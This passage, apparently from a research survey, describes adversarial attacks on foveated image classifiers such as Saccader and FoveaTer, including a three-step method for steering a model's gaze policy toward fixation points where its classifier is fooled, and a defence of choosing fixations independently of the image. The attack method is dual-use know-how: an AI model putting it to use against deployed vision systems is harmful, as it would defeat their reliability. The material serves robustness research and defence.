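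SPSA counts as an indirect attack on the gaze policy because the loss it measures rises when a change to the image moves the gaze to a bad place, but it doesn't target the policy itself.

### Attacking the gaze itself

An attack on the policy would look for places where the classifier is wrong or easily fooled and change the image so that the policy chooses those places.

1. The attacker runs the classifier from every available fixation point. Saccader has 361, FoveaTer 144 and SAFER-AiD 16, so this is cheap.
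2. The attacker picks the points with the highest loss and adds a term to the attack that raises the policy's score for them.
3. At each step, the attacker recomputes the whole sequence, because moving an early glance changes the later ones.

Suppose a perturbation fools a model from 4 of its 16 fixation points. If the model takes one glance at random, it fails 25 percent of the time. If the perturbation also makes the model's fixation policy choose one of those four points 90 percent of the time, the model fails 90 percent of the time, even though the classifier is no easier to fool.

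Saccader's design makes the two goals easy to combine, because the network that chooses positions reads the whole image while the classifier reads only the chosen patches. An L-infinity attacker can use pixels outside those patches to steer the gaze and pixels inside them to fool the classifier, with the full budget for both. Models that also choose when to stop, such as GFNet and FoveaTer in their efficient settings, give the attacker another target, since a perturbation could make the model confident enough to stop after one bad glance. Mukherjee and colleagues turned off early stopping in their tests of GFNet.

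An attacker who controls the gaze can do more damage the more a model's answer varies with its fixation point. Jérémie and colleagues' log-polar network was nearly always wrong from the worst point, without any change to the pixels. Shah and colleagues looked for the best of 49 fixation points for R-Blur, and ran a separate APGD attack with the gaze fixed at each one. Choosing the best point raised accuracy under attack, but by less than it raised accuracy on clean images. The paper doesn't report accuracy at the worst of the 49 points, which is the one an attacker would choose.

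A designer can remove this target by choosing fixation points independently of the image. The drop in performance seems small so far, at about 4 points for SAFER-AiD with random glances and nothing measurable for R-Blur with preset points.
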